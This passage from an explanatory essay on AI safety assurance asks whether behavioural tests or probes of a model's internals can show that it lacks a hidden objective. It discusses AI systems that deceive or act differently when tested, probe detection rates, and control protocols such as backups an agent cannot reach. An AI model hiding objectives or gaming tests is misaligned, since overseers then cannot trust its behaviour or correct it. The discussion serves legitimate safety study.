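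Internal evidence may help distinguish systems that behave the same. Two agents might both leave a folder alone, but through different computations, one of which depends on signs of a test. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of a model's deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 of every 100 flags would still be false alarms. Internal evidence also has the limits described earlier, such as the difficulty of deciding how complex a translation to allow. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that findings about a model's internals can suggest new tests but do not certify its overall safety.

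### Can anyone show that a hazard is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has some ability, or put limits on its bias, but cannot show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none. They also argue that laws and official guidance increasingly call for evidence that behavioural tests cannot provide, while outside testers usually have access only to behaviour.

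One objection is that regulators accept safety cases for aircraft and medical devices even though nobody can test those in every situation. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how such products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions they will meet. Aeroplanes also don't detect tests and behave differently during them, although the software in some diesel cars did reduce emissions only during official tests. Regulators could expose those cars by measuring emissions on the road because they already knew what to measure. But an AI system with a hidden objective might not visibly misbehave until a rare opportunity arises.

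Internal evidence may not be able to show that a hidden objective is absent, because a probe detects a particular pattern of activity and the objective might take another form. Seth and Sankarapu call such evidence necessary but not yet sufficient. They propose a voluntary trial that combines probes, interventions on a model's internal activity, and comparisons of the model before and after safety training. They acknowledge that this could replace one fragile form of assurance with another. Agreement among the three methods would be more convincing than any one alone, though less so if they all relied on the same mistaken idea of what to look for.

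Another approach is to make the argument for safety depend less on the system's goals. Control protocols restrict how people deploy a system so that the risk stays low even if it is misaligned. For the coding agent, this could mean keeping backups it can't alter, so that no data is permanently lost if it deletes the wrong folder. Testers would then have to show that the backups work and that the agent can't reach them, which is more manageable than proving that it will never try to delete anything it shouldn't. Seth and Sankarapu accept that control can limit risk while the protocol holds, but point out that laws often concern the model itself.

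They also say they would change their minds if testers using behaviour alone routinely caught hidden objectives before release, or if trials showed that internal evidence distinguishes aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones no better than well-designed behavioural tests do.
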